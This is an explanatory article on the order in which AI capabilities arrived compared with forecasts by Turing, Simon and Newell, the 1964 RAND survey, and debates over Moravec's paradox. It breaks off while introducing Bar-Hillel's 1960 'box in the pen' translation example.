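# The order in which AI capabilities arrived, compared with what was expected

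## What did the founders of AI expect machines to master first?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that tries to give machines capabilities that require intelligence in people, such as playing chess, translating a letter, proving a theorem or finding the way across a room. Researchers have been forecasting since the late 1940s which capabilities machines would gain and when, so there are now nearly eighty years of events to compare with the forecasts.

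AI capabilities arrived in an order that few people had forecast. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, but twenty years later no program could hold a sensible conversation about chess. Within a few more years, programs learned to converse, write essays and explain jokes, while robots still struggled to clear a dinner table.

Symbolic AI programs reason by applying hand-written rules to symbols, which might stand for chess pieces or propositions. A neural network is a web of simple numerical units joined by connections of adjustable strength. Training changes those strengths, example by example, until the network's outputs are close to the desired ones. A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of text. It does most of this learning in pretraining, the first stage of training, which uses very large amounts of text. Developers usually then train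 it further to follow instructions and solve problems, partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards behaviour that scores well so that it becomes more likely. Researchers compare systems using a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule.

A capability can be said to arrive when someone first demonstrates it, when it becomes reliable, or when it comes into wide use. These events can be decades apart. A team from Georgetown University and IBM first demonstrated computer translation from Russian into English in 1954, but the general public began to use machine translation in large numbers only in the late 1990s. Whether a forecast of "translation by 1975" was right therefore depends on which kind of arrival it meant, and many early forecasters did not specify.

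### Turing's starting points

Alan Turing, the British mathematician who worked out the theory of the general-purpose computer in 1936, considered very early the order in which machines might master skills. In *Intelligent Machinery*, a 1948 report for the National Physical Laboratory near London, he discussed building a complete artificial person, with television cameras for eyes, microphones, loudspeakers and wheels, and letting it roam the countryside to learn for itself. He thought the method sound but far too slow and impractical. He was left with a brain that had little or no body, and he had to find suitable tasks for it.

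Turing suggested five fields: games (chess, noughts and crosses, bridge, poker), the learning of languages, the translation of languages, cryptography, and mathematics. He judged each by how much contact with the outside world it required. Chess and codebreaking require almost none. Translation and mathematics also seemed workable, though less clearly so. He thought learning a language would be the most impressive of the five, since it was the most human, but he doubted that it was feasible because it seemed to depend too much on sense organs and locomotion. The worry is natural, since a child learns the word "cup" by seeing cups and reaching for them.

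Turing thought translation was workable for a machine and language learning was not, which may seem strange. He presumably saw translation as turning one string of symbols into another, much as a codebreaker does, and a machine could perhaps do that without knowing what the words referred to.

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) describes the imitation game, now better known as the Turing test, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to tell which is which. Turing expected that in about fifty years a computer with about a billion bits of storage would play well enough that an average interrogator, after five minutes of questions, would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying it correctly. This forecast about language was optimistic, although a five-minute test with a 30 per cent error rate is not very demanding.

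Turing assumed that arithmetic would not be the machine's weak point. He remarked that a man pretending to be a machine would give himself away at once by being slow and inaccurate at arithmetic. In his sample dialogue, the respondent is asked to add 34957 to 70764, pauses for about thirty seconds, and answers 105621. The correct sum is 105721. Turing does not comment on the error, which is presumably deliberate, since a machine imitating a person would have to get sums wrong now and then.

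Turing estimated that sixty people working steadily for fifty years might write such a program if they matched his pace of about a thousand digits a day and threw nothing away. He preferred to write a program that simulated a child's mind and then educate it. The teacher could use rewards and punishments, an early sketch of what is now called reinforcement learning, and Turing said he had tried this on one simple "child machine" with limited success. Because each reward or punishment carries at most one small signal, he thought the teacher would also need to give the pupil instructions in a symbolic language.

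At this point Turing partly withdrew his objection of 1948. He now argued that it need not matter much if the machine lacked legs and perhaps eyes, because Helen Keller, who was blind and deaf from early childhood, had shown that education can succeed as long as teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions by some means. Yet on the last page, when he considered which fields would be best to start with, he returned to the sense organs. Many people, he said, favoured a very abstract activity such as chess, but one could also argue for giving the machine the best sense organs that money can buy and teaching it to understand and speak English, by pointing at things and naming them as one does with a child. He did not know which was right and thought people should try both.

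### The Logic Theorist

Six years later, a working program supported the argument for starting with something abstract. Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote the Logic Theorist in 1955 and 1956 at the Carnegie Institute of Technology in Pittsburgh and the RAND Corporation, a research organisation in California. They designed it to prove theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, the treatise in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell tried to derive mathematics from logic.

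One can in principle find a proof by brute force: start from the axioms, apply every permitted rule in every possible way, and wait until the theorem turns up. The trouble is the waiting. Each step multiplies the number of formulas, so even a fairly short proof lies hidden among more candidates than a computer could list. The Logic Theorist worked backwards from the theorem, and it used heuristics, rules of thumb that usually shorten a search but do not guarantee success. It had three main ways of proceeding:

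- Substitution. The program looked for an axiom or an already proved theorem that would turn into the goal if it replaced the variables or rewrote a logical connective by its definition.
- Detachment. To prove B, it looked for a known theorem of the form "A implies B", and then set itself the new problem of proving A.
- Chaining. To prove "A implies C", it looked for a known theorem "A implies B", and then tried to prove "B implies C".

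One of the first theorems in the relevant chapter, (p → ¬p) → ¬p, or "if p implies not-p, then not-p", is a simple example of the method. One of the axioms is (A ∨ A) → A, or "if A or A, then A". Substituting ¬p for A gives (¬p ∨ ¬p) → ¬p. *Principia* defines p → q as ¬p ∨ q, so ¬p ∨ ¬p can be rewritten as p → ¬p, which gives the theorem. To find this proof, the program had to pick out the one axiom that resembled the theorem, which it did with simple tests of similarity. Where no substitution worked, it used detachment and chaining to produce subproblems, then tried to solve those in turn.

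The Logic Theorist proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in chapter 2 of *Principia Mathematica*. The theorems were decades old and not hard for a logician, but its creators cared more about how the program found the proofs. No known procedure led straight to a proof, so the program searched a huge space of possibilities selectively, as they believed people do, and finished in minutes on a 1950s computer. If chess, engineering design and management also depended on selective search, the same approach ought to work for them.

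In a 1957 lecture to operations researchers, who apply mathematics to planning and scheduling, Simon and Newell argued that computers could now begin to work on ill-structured problems. Well-structured problems can be stated in numbers and solved by a known method, but most important decisions, they said, are ill-structured. An executive drafting a sick-leave policy, for example, is looking for words, and no formula will supply them. Simon delivered the lecture, and the economics blog Conversable Economist reprints long passages of it.

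Simon and Newell acknowledged that successful programs were "still very few". Besides their own, they could cite a program by Oliver Selfridge and Gerald Dinneen that learned to tell two printed characters apart, one that designed small electric motors to a customer's specification, one that played "a pretty fair game of checkers", and several that knew the rudiments of chess. The ILLIAC computer at the University of Illinois was composing music, and a competent judge had told Simon that the result was aesthetically interesting. Research on translation was also under way. The examples covered perception, engineering, games, art and language, all on a small scale, and Simon and Newell concluded from them that such programs would quickly become more capable.

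### Four predictions for 1967

The lecture then made four predictions for the next ten years. A digital computer would be the world's chess champion, unless the rules barred it. A computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. A computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. And most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about such programs.

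None of this had happened by 1967. The chess prediction came true thirty years late, in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match.

The theorem is harder to date because of the word "important". In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map. They used a computer to check a very large number of cases, but devised the strategy of the proof themselves. A better candidate is the Robbins conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since the 1930s. William McCune's program EQP, at Argonne National Laboratory, found a proof in 1996 without human guidance on the steps, though mathematicians may disagree on how important the result is.

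There is no agreed test for music. In 1997 a concert audience in Oregon mistook a piece written by the composer David Cope's program in the style of Bach for real Bach, but many critics were unimpressed, then and later. The fourth prediction, about psychology, failed because most theories in the field are still verbal, although computer models became one of its branches.

Three of the four predictions came true within about a year of each other, some thirty years after the deadline, if the theorem and the music are judged generously. In September 1998, sixteen months after Kasparov's defeat, the philosopher William Rapaport wrote to Simon to ask where the chess prediction had appeared in print. In their exchange, *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), Simon supplied the reference and gave a generous assessment of the four predictions, calling them "a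 highly successful exercise in futurology". He wrote that he would make them again in an equivalent position, and for the same reasons.

He did not say in the email what he counted as success. The defence works if a forecast is mainly a claim about what machines will ever be able to do, since many people in 1957 would have denied that a computer could ever beat a world champion. But Simon wrote "within ten years" into all four predictions, and the defence fails if that deadline was part of the claim. He also gave very little indication of order, because he set the same deadline for all four, so chess, mathematics, music and psychology were to arrive more or less together.

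### The RAND survey of 1964

*Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964) gives an explicit expected order for the arrival of AI capabilities. It describes a survey that T. J. Gordon and Olaf Helmer ran for RAND. They wanted systematic expert judgement on the next fifty years without the distortions of a committee, where people defer to the most eminent member or refuse to abandon an opinion they have stated aloud. They used the Delphi technique, in which the experts never meet. The experts fill in a series of questionnaires, and between rounds the organisers tell them how the group answered and why some members dissent, and invite them to reconsider.

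Gordon and Helmer approached about 150 people, and 82 answered at least one questionnaire. Slightly more than half of these worked for RAND, 35 as staff and 7 as consultants. According to Red Analysis' *04 Delphi* (2016), the respondents included the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke and the physicist Dennis Gabor. The six panels covered scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, war prevention and weapons. Each panel went through four rounds about two months apart. Panels returned an average of 14.5 questionnaires per round, so a date from the automation panel reflects the opinions of about fifteen people.

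For each development, the organisers worked out the year by which each respondent gave it an even chance of having happened. They reported the median of these years and the quartiles, the two dates that enclose the middle half of the answers. The gap between the quartiles grew steadily the further ahead the median was. If the median was x years ahead, the quartiles were on average about two-thirds of x and five-thirds of x years ahead, so an event expected in 2000 had quartiles near 1988 and 2024.

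Both panels expected machine translation early. The science panel ranked automated language translators between new ultra-light materials (median 1971) and reliable weather forecasts (median 1975), which puts translation in the early 1970s, within about ten years of the survey. The automation panel gave 1974 to 1979 for a stricter item, a translator with correct grammar. It expected around the same time automatic libraries, automated searches of legal information, and enough office automation to displace a quarter of the existing work force.

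The panel next expected management to make widespread use of automatic decision-making in industry and national planning, in 1979. It expected the automated interpretation of medical symptoms to follow, and then the widespread use of robots as household servants, refuse collectors and sewer inspectors. It forecast a machine that would understand standard IQ tests and score above 150 for 1990. It expected automated highways and self-steering cars later, and then a direct link between brain and computer, which had a median forecast of 2010.

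The IQ item shows how much a predicted date can depend on wording. At first the panel was asked when computing machines would become the most significant intelligence on earth. Gordon and Helmer found this too vague and asked about an IQ test score instead, which gave a median of 1995. In the last round they explained that "comprehend" meant only the ability to respond to questions printed in English, possibly with diagrams. The median moved to 1990, and the interquartile range narrowed from 1985–2025 to 1984–2000. That range is narrow by the survey's own standard for a development 26 years away, a sign that the panel was unusually confident that a machine would soon read and answer written English.

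Gordon and Helmer admitted that perhaps a majority of their survey's questions were ambiguous, and that in several cases they had asked for a single date for something "inherently a matter of gradual development". They also warned that such a survey could not uncover unexpected breakthroughs, only narrow down the dates of things that people could already extrapolate from the present.

*How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (Bauman, 2020), a short retrospective on RAND's website, counts automated translators among the predictions that came true, and Red Analysis also lists them as on target. Automated translation did arrive, but neither source addresses the timing. The 1964 panel had predicted it for the early 1970s, when no machine could produce a translation that a reader would trust without checking.

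### Did the early forecasters expect logic first and language last?

According to a common account, the founders of AI thought logic would be easy for machines and language would be hardest, and they turned out to be wrong. Turing's 1948 list gives this account some support, since games and codes look promising on it and language learning looks infeasible. The success of the Logic Theorist also lends it some support.

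The rest of the evidence suggests that the founders saw language and music as early goals, alongside chess. Turing included translation on the same list as a reasonable place to begin, and in 1950 he proposed teaching a machine English as an equal alternative to chess. Simon and Newell predicted success in music within ten years, as they did for chess and theorem-proving, and mentioned translation among the projects already in progress. Translation was also one of the first items on the RAND science panel's list, far ahead of anything resembling general intelligence. The belief that machines would need a complete artificial mind before they could handle language spread mostly later, after early machine translation had disappointed its funders.

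The forecasters' largest error was in the dates, and it was fairly uniform. Chess came thirty years late. Translation reached wide use about twenty-five years after the RAND panel's median forecast, and a machine that could answer an IQ test set in ordinary English took at least thirty years longer than the panel predicted. If everything had arrived thirty years late, the forecasters would still have been right about the order.

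The RAND panel expected robot servants to be in widespread use at some point between 1979 and 1990, before a machine capable of a high IQ score was even available. Adding thirty years moves that range to between 2009 and 2020, but by 2020 households had robot vacuum cleaners and very little else of the kind. The panel got the order wrong as well as the date, and physical work in untidy surroundings fell furthest behind. The roboticist Hans Moravec made this gap between reasoning and bodily skill famous in the 1980s, and people now call it Moravec's paradox.

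In 1948, Turing sorted possible fields for machine intelligence by how much contact with the outside world each one needed. This has been a good guide to what would be difficult, but he was wrong to put learning languages among the fields that needed a lot of contact.

These forecasts come from a small group of enthusiasts, many connected with RAND, so they cannot show what computer scientists in general believed. They are still enough to refute the claim that everyone expected machines to master language last.

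### Arrivals from 1945 to 2025

| Capability | Date | Sense of arrival | System |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long calculations at electronic speed | 1945 | First demonstrated | ENIAC |
| Translating selected Russian sentences into English | 1954 | First demonstrated | Georgetown–IBM system |
| Proving known theorems of logic | 1956 | First demonstrated | Logic Theorist |
| Composing music | 1957 | First demonstrated | Programs on the ILLIAC computer |
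| Proving an open mathematical conjecture | 1996 | First demonstrated | EQP |
| Beating the world chess champion in a match | 1997 | First demonstrated | Deep Blue |
| Rough translation for the general public | 1998 | In wide use | SYSTRAN, through AltaVista's Babel Fish |
| Sorting photographs into a thousand categories | 2015 | Reliable | ResNet |
| Beating a top professional at Go | 2016 | First demonstrated | AlphaGo |
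| Writing several paragraphs of fluent prose | 2019 | First demonstrated | GPT-2 |
| Beating professionals at six-player poker | 2019 | First demonstrated | Pluribus |
| Driving a taxi with nobody at the wheel, in part of one city | 2020 | Reliable | Waymo |
| Suggesting program code as a programmer types | 2022 | In wide use | GitHub Copilot |
| Open-ended conversation | 2022 | In wide use | ChatGPT |
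| Being taken for the human more often than real people in a five-minute imitation game | 2025 | First demonstrated | GPT-4.5 |
| Gold-medal score on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2025 | First demonstrated | Gemini Deep Think and an experimental OpenAI model |

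## What does Moravec's paradox claim, and is it true?

Hans Moravec, who built mobile robots at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote in *Mind Children* (1988) that it was fairly easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but "difficult or impossible" to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. Other writers have since turned the remark into a general law that whatever is hard for people is easy for computers, and vice versa.

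People now use the name "Moravec's paradox" for three claims. The first is an observation about the machines of the 1980s. The second is an explanation, that evolution had far longer to perfect seeing and walking than logic. The third is a prediction that capabilities will keep arriving in this order, so that machines will do scientific research before they fold laundry. The observation could be correct even if the explanation and the prediction are wrong.

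### What Moravec, Minsky, Brooks and Pinker observed

In *The Universal Robot* (1991), Moravec described how the surprise arose. By 1965, programs could prove theorems, solve calculus problems and play good checkers. In the early 1970s, groups at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Stanford connected cameras and robot arms to their computers. The reasoning programs did about as well as first-year college students, but the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a table, and often failed completely. The gap remained when he wrote. Carnegie Mellon had two desk-sized computers that played chess at grandmaster level if someone typed in the moves, but a machine that could find and move ordinary chess pieces was complex and unreliable.

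This is a fair account of the period, except perhaps for the intelligence tests. Programs could handle particular kinds of test question. In *Why People Think Computers Can't* (1982), Marvin Minsky cites a program his student T. G. Evans finished in 1964 that reasoned by analogy about geometric figures. But no program of the 1980s could work through a whole test printed in English, an ability the RAND panel had forecast for 1990.

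Minsky, one of the founders of AI, had run into the same difficulty at MIT in the late 1960s, when he and Seymour Papert set out to build a robot that could stack children's blocks. *Easy Things Are Hard*, a section of his book *The Society of Mind* (1986), describes the hundreds of small programs that he, Papert and their students had to write. Some found the edges of the blocks, some recognised the robot's own hand, and others used touch to check what the camera showed. The robot also needed a way to avoid taking blocks from the tower it was building, which would be obvious to a child.

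Minsky offered an explanation for why nobody had expected this. He argued that people are least aware of what their minds do best, because they mostly notice a mental process when it goes wrong. He concluded that offhand judgements about which human abilities are simple cannot be trusted. If he was right, researchers who used their own sense of effort to forecast AI were bound to misjudge perception.

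Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, partly blamed the choice of problems. He later wrote that early researchers had treated intelligence as whatever "highly educated male scientists found challenging", such as chess and symbolic integration, and left out what any small child can do. In the 1980s he began building robots that sensed and acted without a separate reasoning program.

The psychologist Steven Pinker gave the paradox its most quotable form in *The Language Instinct* (1994), writing that "the hard problems are easy and the easy problems are hard". He also broadened it to include language, since his examples of a four-year-old's abilities were recognising a face, lifting a pencil, walking across a room and answering a question. He predicted that the jobs of stock analysts, petrochemical engineers and parole board members were at risk, while those of gardeners, receptionists and cooks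 were safe for decades.

### Moravec's argument from computing power

Moravec explained the paradox through evolution. For hundreds of millions of years, animals survived by seeing and moving, and natural selection organised large parts of the brain to do this efficiently. People don't admire these abilities because everyone has them. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and Moravec thought the brain was still rather bad at it, so that logic seems difficult only because people do it with brains that evolved for other things.

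If this is right, a computer should need far more power to match the brain at seeing than at logic. Moravec tried to work out how much more by looking at the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye, which detects edges and movement before it passes signals to the brain. Robot vision programs did a similar job, so he could compare the two. *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (Moravec, 1998) sets out the calculation:

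- About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, and each reports on edges or movement in one small patch of the image.
- A vision program needs about 100 computer instructions to detect one edge or movement, so a complete image takes about 100 million instructions.
- The retina processes about ten images a second, which makes a billion instructions a second.
- The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it should take about 100 trillion instructions a second.

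The last step is the weakest, since it assumes that the rest of the brain does as much useful computing per cubic centimetre as the retina. Moravec had earlier scaled up by the number of neurons and got a figure ten times lower. Moravec, in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), gives a candid history of his estimates:

| When he made the estimate | Operations per second to match the brain | When he expected the hardware |
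|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1 trillion | In about ten years, with an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme |
| Mid-1980s, for *Mind Children* | 10 trillion | By 2020 or 2030, in a $10,000 computer |
| 1990s, for his next book, *Robot* | 100 trillion | By about 2030, in a $1,000 computer |

Even the lowest figure seemed absurdly pessimistic in 1974, when the computers available to AI researchers ran about a million operations a second. Moravec's adviser at Stanford, John McCarthy, joked that the field needed two Newtons and three Einsteins. He thought existing computers were already fast enough and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs.

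Moravec expected perception to stop being hard for machines. In 1991 he estimated that an average computer was a million times better than a person at arithmetic, about equal in narrow areas such as chess and theorem-proving, and a million times worse at perception and movement. He observed that machine calculation had improved a thousandfold every twenty years for most of the century, a rate that would close a millionfold gap in forty years.

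Moravec therefore expected general-purpose robots with the brainpower of a reptile between 2000 and 2010, robots that learned from reward and punishment in the following decade, and robots that rehearsed tasks in simulation between 2020 and 2030. Reasoning programs would meanwhile become "quite superhuman", and engineers would combine them with the robots between 2030 and 2040. His dates for the robots were much too early, since he expected some of the first generation to clean bathrooms and cook gourmet meals. But he clearly regarded the paradox as a temporary result of slow hardware. He argued in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) that AI tends to improve as fast as researchers get faster machines.

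### Does the pattern come from the choice of tasks?

In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, published in January 2026, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that nobody has tested the paradox and that it cannot predict which problems will be easy for AI. A proper test would measure how hard each task in a sample is for people and for machines and plot the results, but the sample is difficult to choose.

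Many tasks are easy for both people and machines, such as judging how bright an image is or playing noughts and crosses. Programmers handle these every day, and nobody writes papers about them. Many others are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices, picking hit songs or reading undeciphered ancient scripts, and researchers tend to avoid these because they make so little progress. That leaves tasks like football, which people can play and robots can't, and tasks like searching the web, which machines do far better than people. AI researchers find both kinds interesting, so these are the examples they remember.

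To see how strong this effect can be, suppose 100 tasks are split evenly among the four cells of a two-by-two table, and researchers notice 23 of the 25 tasks in each interesting cell but only 2 of the 25 in each dull one.

| | Easy for machines | Hard for machines |
|---|---|---|
| Easy for people | 25 tasks, 2 noticed | 25 tasks, 23 noticed |
| Hard for people | 25 tasks, 23 noticed | 25 tasks, 2 noticed |

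For a table with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* in the bottom row, the correlation is (*ad* − *bc*) divided by the square root of (*a*+*b*)(*c*+*d*)(*a*+*c*)(*b*+*d*). The correlation is zero across all 100 tasks, so human difficulty does not predict machine difficulty. Among the 50 tasks that researchers noticed, it is (2×2 − 23×23)/625, or −0.84, which looks like a strong inverse relationship.

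The same filter can make a positive correlation look negative. If 40 tasks were easy for both humans and AI, 40 were hard for both, and 10 fell in each of the other two cells, the true correlation would be +0.6. Researchers who noticed the same proportions as before, 92 per cent of the interesting tasks and 8 per cent of the dull ones, would find −0.48.

This is a serious objection to the general law, although it can't establish the true correlation, because nobody has a list of all possible tasks. It is a much weaker objection to Moravec's original observation. The researchers who connected cameras to their programs in the 1970s expected block-stacking to work, so they learned something real about vision and movement when it failed, even if they ignored many dull tasks.

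### Two recent comparisons

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks on an ordinary computer, offers some evidence against the general law. It compares the estimated time each task would take a person with the average score of five AI agents, programs that operate the computer by themselves. Of the tasks estimated to take a person more than two hours, 76.3 per cent were also hard for the agents, compared with 57.4 per cent of those taking thirty minutes to two hours and 44.4 per cent of shorter ones. Tasks that were harder for people were therefore generally harder for the agents too, which is the opposite of what the law predicts.

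The short tasks complicate this result. Only 11.1 per cent of them were easy for the agents, which the developers attributed to the demands of perception and interaction, an explanation close to Moravec's. But benchmark designers have good reason to leave out tasks that machines already do well, so Narayanan's filter may apply here too.

Li, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models*, came closer to testing the comparison with a one-year-old. They wrote 1,503 questions about images and videos to test twelve abilities, arranged by the age at which children acquire them. A question on object permanence, the knowledge that things still exist when hidden, might show a ball under one of several cups and ask where it is after the cups are shuffled. Abilities that children acquire later included working out what someone intends and how a mechanism behaves.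 They tested 230 models that accept both images and text, the newest from early 2025.

The models did significantly worse on the abilities that children acquire first. Larger models did better than small ones on the later abilities, but size helped much less, or not at all, with the early ones. This supports a version of the paradox, but not quite the popular one, because people scored consistently well on both kinds of question and the comparison included nothing that adults find hard.

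The study also found that a model's score on the later abilities did not depend on its score on the early ones that are supposed to underlie them. *The Philosophical Foundations of Growing AI Like A Child* (2025) attributes the paradox to this missing link between simple and complex abilities. But in *Mind Children*, Moravec had claimed that reasoning works only because older sensory and motor knowledge supports it. If models can reason without that support, this part of his theory is wrong, at least for machines. Li and colleagues suspect instead that the models rely on shortcuts, patterns that usually give the right answer without understanding.

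### Closed and open domains

Narayanan also doubts that reasoning is easy for machines. Moravec had in mind programs like STRIPS, a planning system from the 1970s that solved problems such as how to stack blocks in a given order. These programs worked in closed domains, where a complete set of rules fixes what can happen, as in chess. They were brittle in open domains, such as law or medicine, because anything might turn out to be relevant and the program needed common sense. Common sense is supposed to be easy for people and hard for machines, so if open-ended reasoning depends on it, only reasoning in closed domains was ever easy for computers.

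This seems right about the early programs, and Moravec partly conceded it in 1991, when he wrote that computers matched people only in "very narrow areas of rational thought". It also explains the record better than a division between mind and body does. Checkers, theorem-proving and chess, which all came early, are closed domains. Narayanan wrote in January 2026 that reasoning good enough to replace human experts in law or scientific research was still unsolved. He suggested that the reason might be a shortage of reliable feedback, which would be unrelated to evolution.

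Narayanan's other counterexample is computer vision. People cited it as a standard case of the paradox until 2012, when neural networks running on graphics chips became much better at recognising objects. The main ideas behind those networks dated from the 1980s, before *Mind Children* appeared. Anyone who relied on the paradox in 2010 to predict that machines would keep failing to recognise cats would soon have been wrong. He thinks that people who feel safe from robots today may be making the same mistake.

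Vision is a poor counterexample to Moravec's own argument, though. He had said that computers would be capable of perception once they were fast enough, and vision systems succeeded when researchers began using much faster chips. He was wrong about the method. In 1991 he listed neural networks among the 1980s fads that produced simple demonstrations and then got stuck on real problems.

### Erdil's repair

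In *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (December 2024), Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI, tried to strengthen the evolutionary explanation. Erdil pointed out that the evolutionary age of an ability can't be all that matters, because basic communication is very old, yet computers exchange information with each other far faster than people do.

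Another problem is the genome's limited capacity to store evolution's experience. Moravec wrote that the brain's sensory and motor regions encode a billion years of it. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells. If each one holds one byte, that comes to 100 terabytes. The human genome has about three billion base pairs, or 750 megabytes at two bits each (Erdil gives 400 megabytes). That is more than 100,000 times too small to specify the strength of every connection. The genome can only describe the brain's general layout, some basic instincts and the way the brain learns, and each person has to learn the rest. On this view, evolution designed the network and the training method but did not train the network itself.

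The argument from the genome's small size rules out the idea that people inherit something like a finished neural network for vision, but it may not show much more than that. A foal can walk within hours of birth, so a small genome can evidently pass on a good deal of motor skill, presumably as compact rules for wiring the brain.

If each brain learns during its own lifetime, one can estimate how much computing that learning takes. Each synapse fires between 1 and 100 times a second, and Erdil counts each firing as roughly one arithmetic operation:

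10¹⁴ synapses × 1 to 100 firings per second = 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ operations per second

A person lives for about a billion seconds (10⁹) before the age of 30:

10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ operations per second × 10⁹ seconds = 10²³ to 10²⁵ operations

Moravec's final estimate of 100 trillion operations a second is at the bottom of the first range. Erdil compares the brain's raw computing power to that of one H100, a chip Nvidia released in 2022. By that comparison, the hardware arrived about when Moravec expected, but it cost many times the $1,000 he predicted.

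The largest AI systems of 2024 were trained with more computing than Erdil estimates a human brain does in a lifetime, and with far more data. He argues that if their learning methods were as good as the brain's, they would have been superhuman at everything. They weren't, so he concludes that the brain must have better methods for some tasks. He expects these to be old tasks that also made a large difference to survival and reproduction, because natural selection would have improved the brain's methods most for those. Seeing and moving meet both conditions. Abstract reasoning is too new, and communication, though old, brings little advantage to an individual who is good at it when the rest of the species is bad at it.

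Erdil proposes a way to identify such tasks without knowing their history. Where selection has been strong, people should end up with similar abilities. Nobody has a metabolism ten times as efficient as their neighbour's, but one mathematician might well be ten times as productive as another. People tend to call a task hard when the best performers are far ahead of everyone else, so they underestimate the difficulty of tasks that everybody does well. He predicts that the wider the gap between the median person and the best, given equal training, the earlier machines should take over the task. He therefore expected early automation of abstract work in mathematics and science, software engineering, art that needs no physical skill, and large parts of senior management.

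The rule is hard to apply because the size of a gap depends on how one measures it. Tennis is a highly physical skill, yet the best players are also vastly better than the median person. Equal training would narrow that gap, but nobody knows by how much, and the same is true of mathematics. Erdil offers the rule only as one signal among many.

*A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (Schaal, 2025) uses the rule to rate about 19,000 work tasks from an American government database. AI models scored each task on how much people differ at it, the amount of training data, the need for unwritten know-how and the brain's advantage in learning methods. Management, science and engineering were rated most exposed to automation, and maintenance, farming and construction least exposed. The scores correlate at 0.72 with an earlier index of exposure to language models. But that index also consists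 of ratings by people and AI, so the correlation does not show that either index matches what machines have actually taken over.

### What the paradox implies about language

Language models are a counterexample to the popular version of Moravec's paradox if it is meant as a permanent law, because nearly everyone finds conversation easy and language models now converse fluently.

Language models do not contradict Moravec's 1988 remark, which is about perception and mobility and does not mention language. They are harder to reconcile with his 1991 essay, which grouped common-sense knowledge with perception as things for which computers were a million times too weak. He complained that a medical program might prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle. He expected the fastest progress on such problems to come from robotics, as machines slowly built up a working knowledge of taps and kitchen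 counters. Language models instead learned a great deal about such objects from text.

Pinker's broader version of the paradox did worse. Machines can now answer a four-year-old's questions and most of an adult's, but they still can't reliably clear up a kitchen. Receptionists, whose jobs he expected to be safer than those of stock analysts, no longer look much safer. In 1982 Minsky argued that anyone who can understand an ordinary conversation must have most of the mental power of the greatest thinkers. If that were true of machines, ChatGPT should have been close to genius in 2022, when it still made mistakes in simple arithmetic. Either ChatGPT did not understand its conversations in Minsky's sense, or understanding a conversation takes less mental power than he thought.

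*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) keeps to Moravec's contrast between locomotion and chess, but some recent writers have extended the paradox to social skills. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) says that AI "currently suffers" from the paradox, and lists socialising and recognising emotions alongside grasping an object. Including social skills is hard to defend for written conversation, because millions of people already use chatbots for company and advice.

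The evolutionary explanation does better. Language evolved much later than vision or movement, so it should be easier to automate, and it did arrive before robots with human dexterity. But by the same reasoning it should also have come before vision, and programs could reliably sort photographs into a thousand categories by 2015, seven years before ChatGPT. Defenders can reply that sorting photographs is only a small part of seeing, and the results on object permanence give them some support.

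Erdil ranks language as harder than chess and easier than muscle control. Machines acquired these abilities in that order, but he was writing two years after ChatGPT appeared, so his ranking of language can't count as a successful forecast. He also expected car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons to be automated later than researchers and programmers, and that prediction is a better test.

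## Why was language thought to require full human intelligence, and what happened when machines acquired it?

From about 1960, many AI researchers believed that a machine could not properly understand language until it could do nearly everything else the human mind can do. They later called problems that require such broad ability "AI-complete". Minsky's claim that following an ordinary conversation takes most of the mental power of a great thinker was an extreme version of this view.

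The computer scientist Fanya Montalvo coined the term "AI-complete" in the 1980s, by analogy with "NP-complete" in the theory of computation. A fast method for any one NP-complete problem would yield a fast method for all the others. Similarly, anyone who solved an AI-complete problem would have solved all of AI. Theorists have proved that particular problems are NP-complete, but researchers mostly called a problem AI-complete because every attempt to solve it had failed.

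The Jargon File, a dictionary of programmers' slang, gives seeing and using language as well as a person does as two examples of *AI-complete* problems. According to the 1991 version, all attempts to solve them had failed because of the amount of context and "intelligence" they seemed to require. The 2003 version repeats the remark with a new date.

Stuart Shapiro, in *Artificial Intelligence*, an encyclopedia article from the 1990s, gives a short version of the argument for language. With its assumptions filled in, it has four steps:

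- To understand ordinary sentences, a machine needs knowledge of the world as well as grammar and vocabulary.
- Sentences can be about anything, so no limited stock of knowledge is enough.
- People have put nearly everything they know into words, or could do so.
- A machine with a complete command of language would therefore have all that knowledge and be a complete intelligent system.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom still thought that anyone who built an AI with an adult's understanding of language would very probably have built one that could do everything else human intelligence can do, or would be very close to it.

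### The box in the pen

The best-known example, which predates the term, comes from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a philosopher at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. He had worked on machine translation at MIT and came to believe that his colleagues' goal was unattainable. In *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, Bar-Hillel (1960) gives a short story in which Little John looks for his toy box, finds it, and is happy. He places the sentence "The box was in the pen" in the middle of the story.

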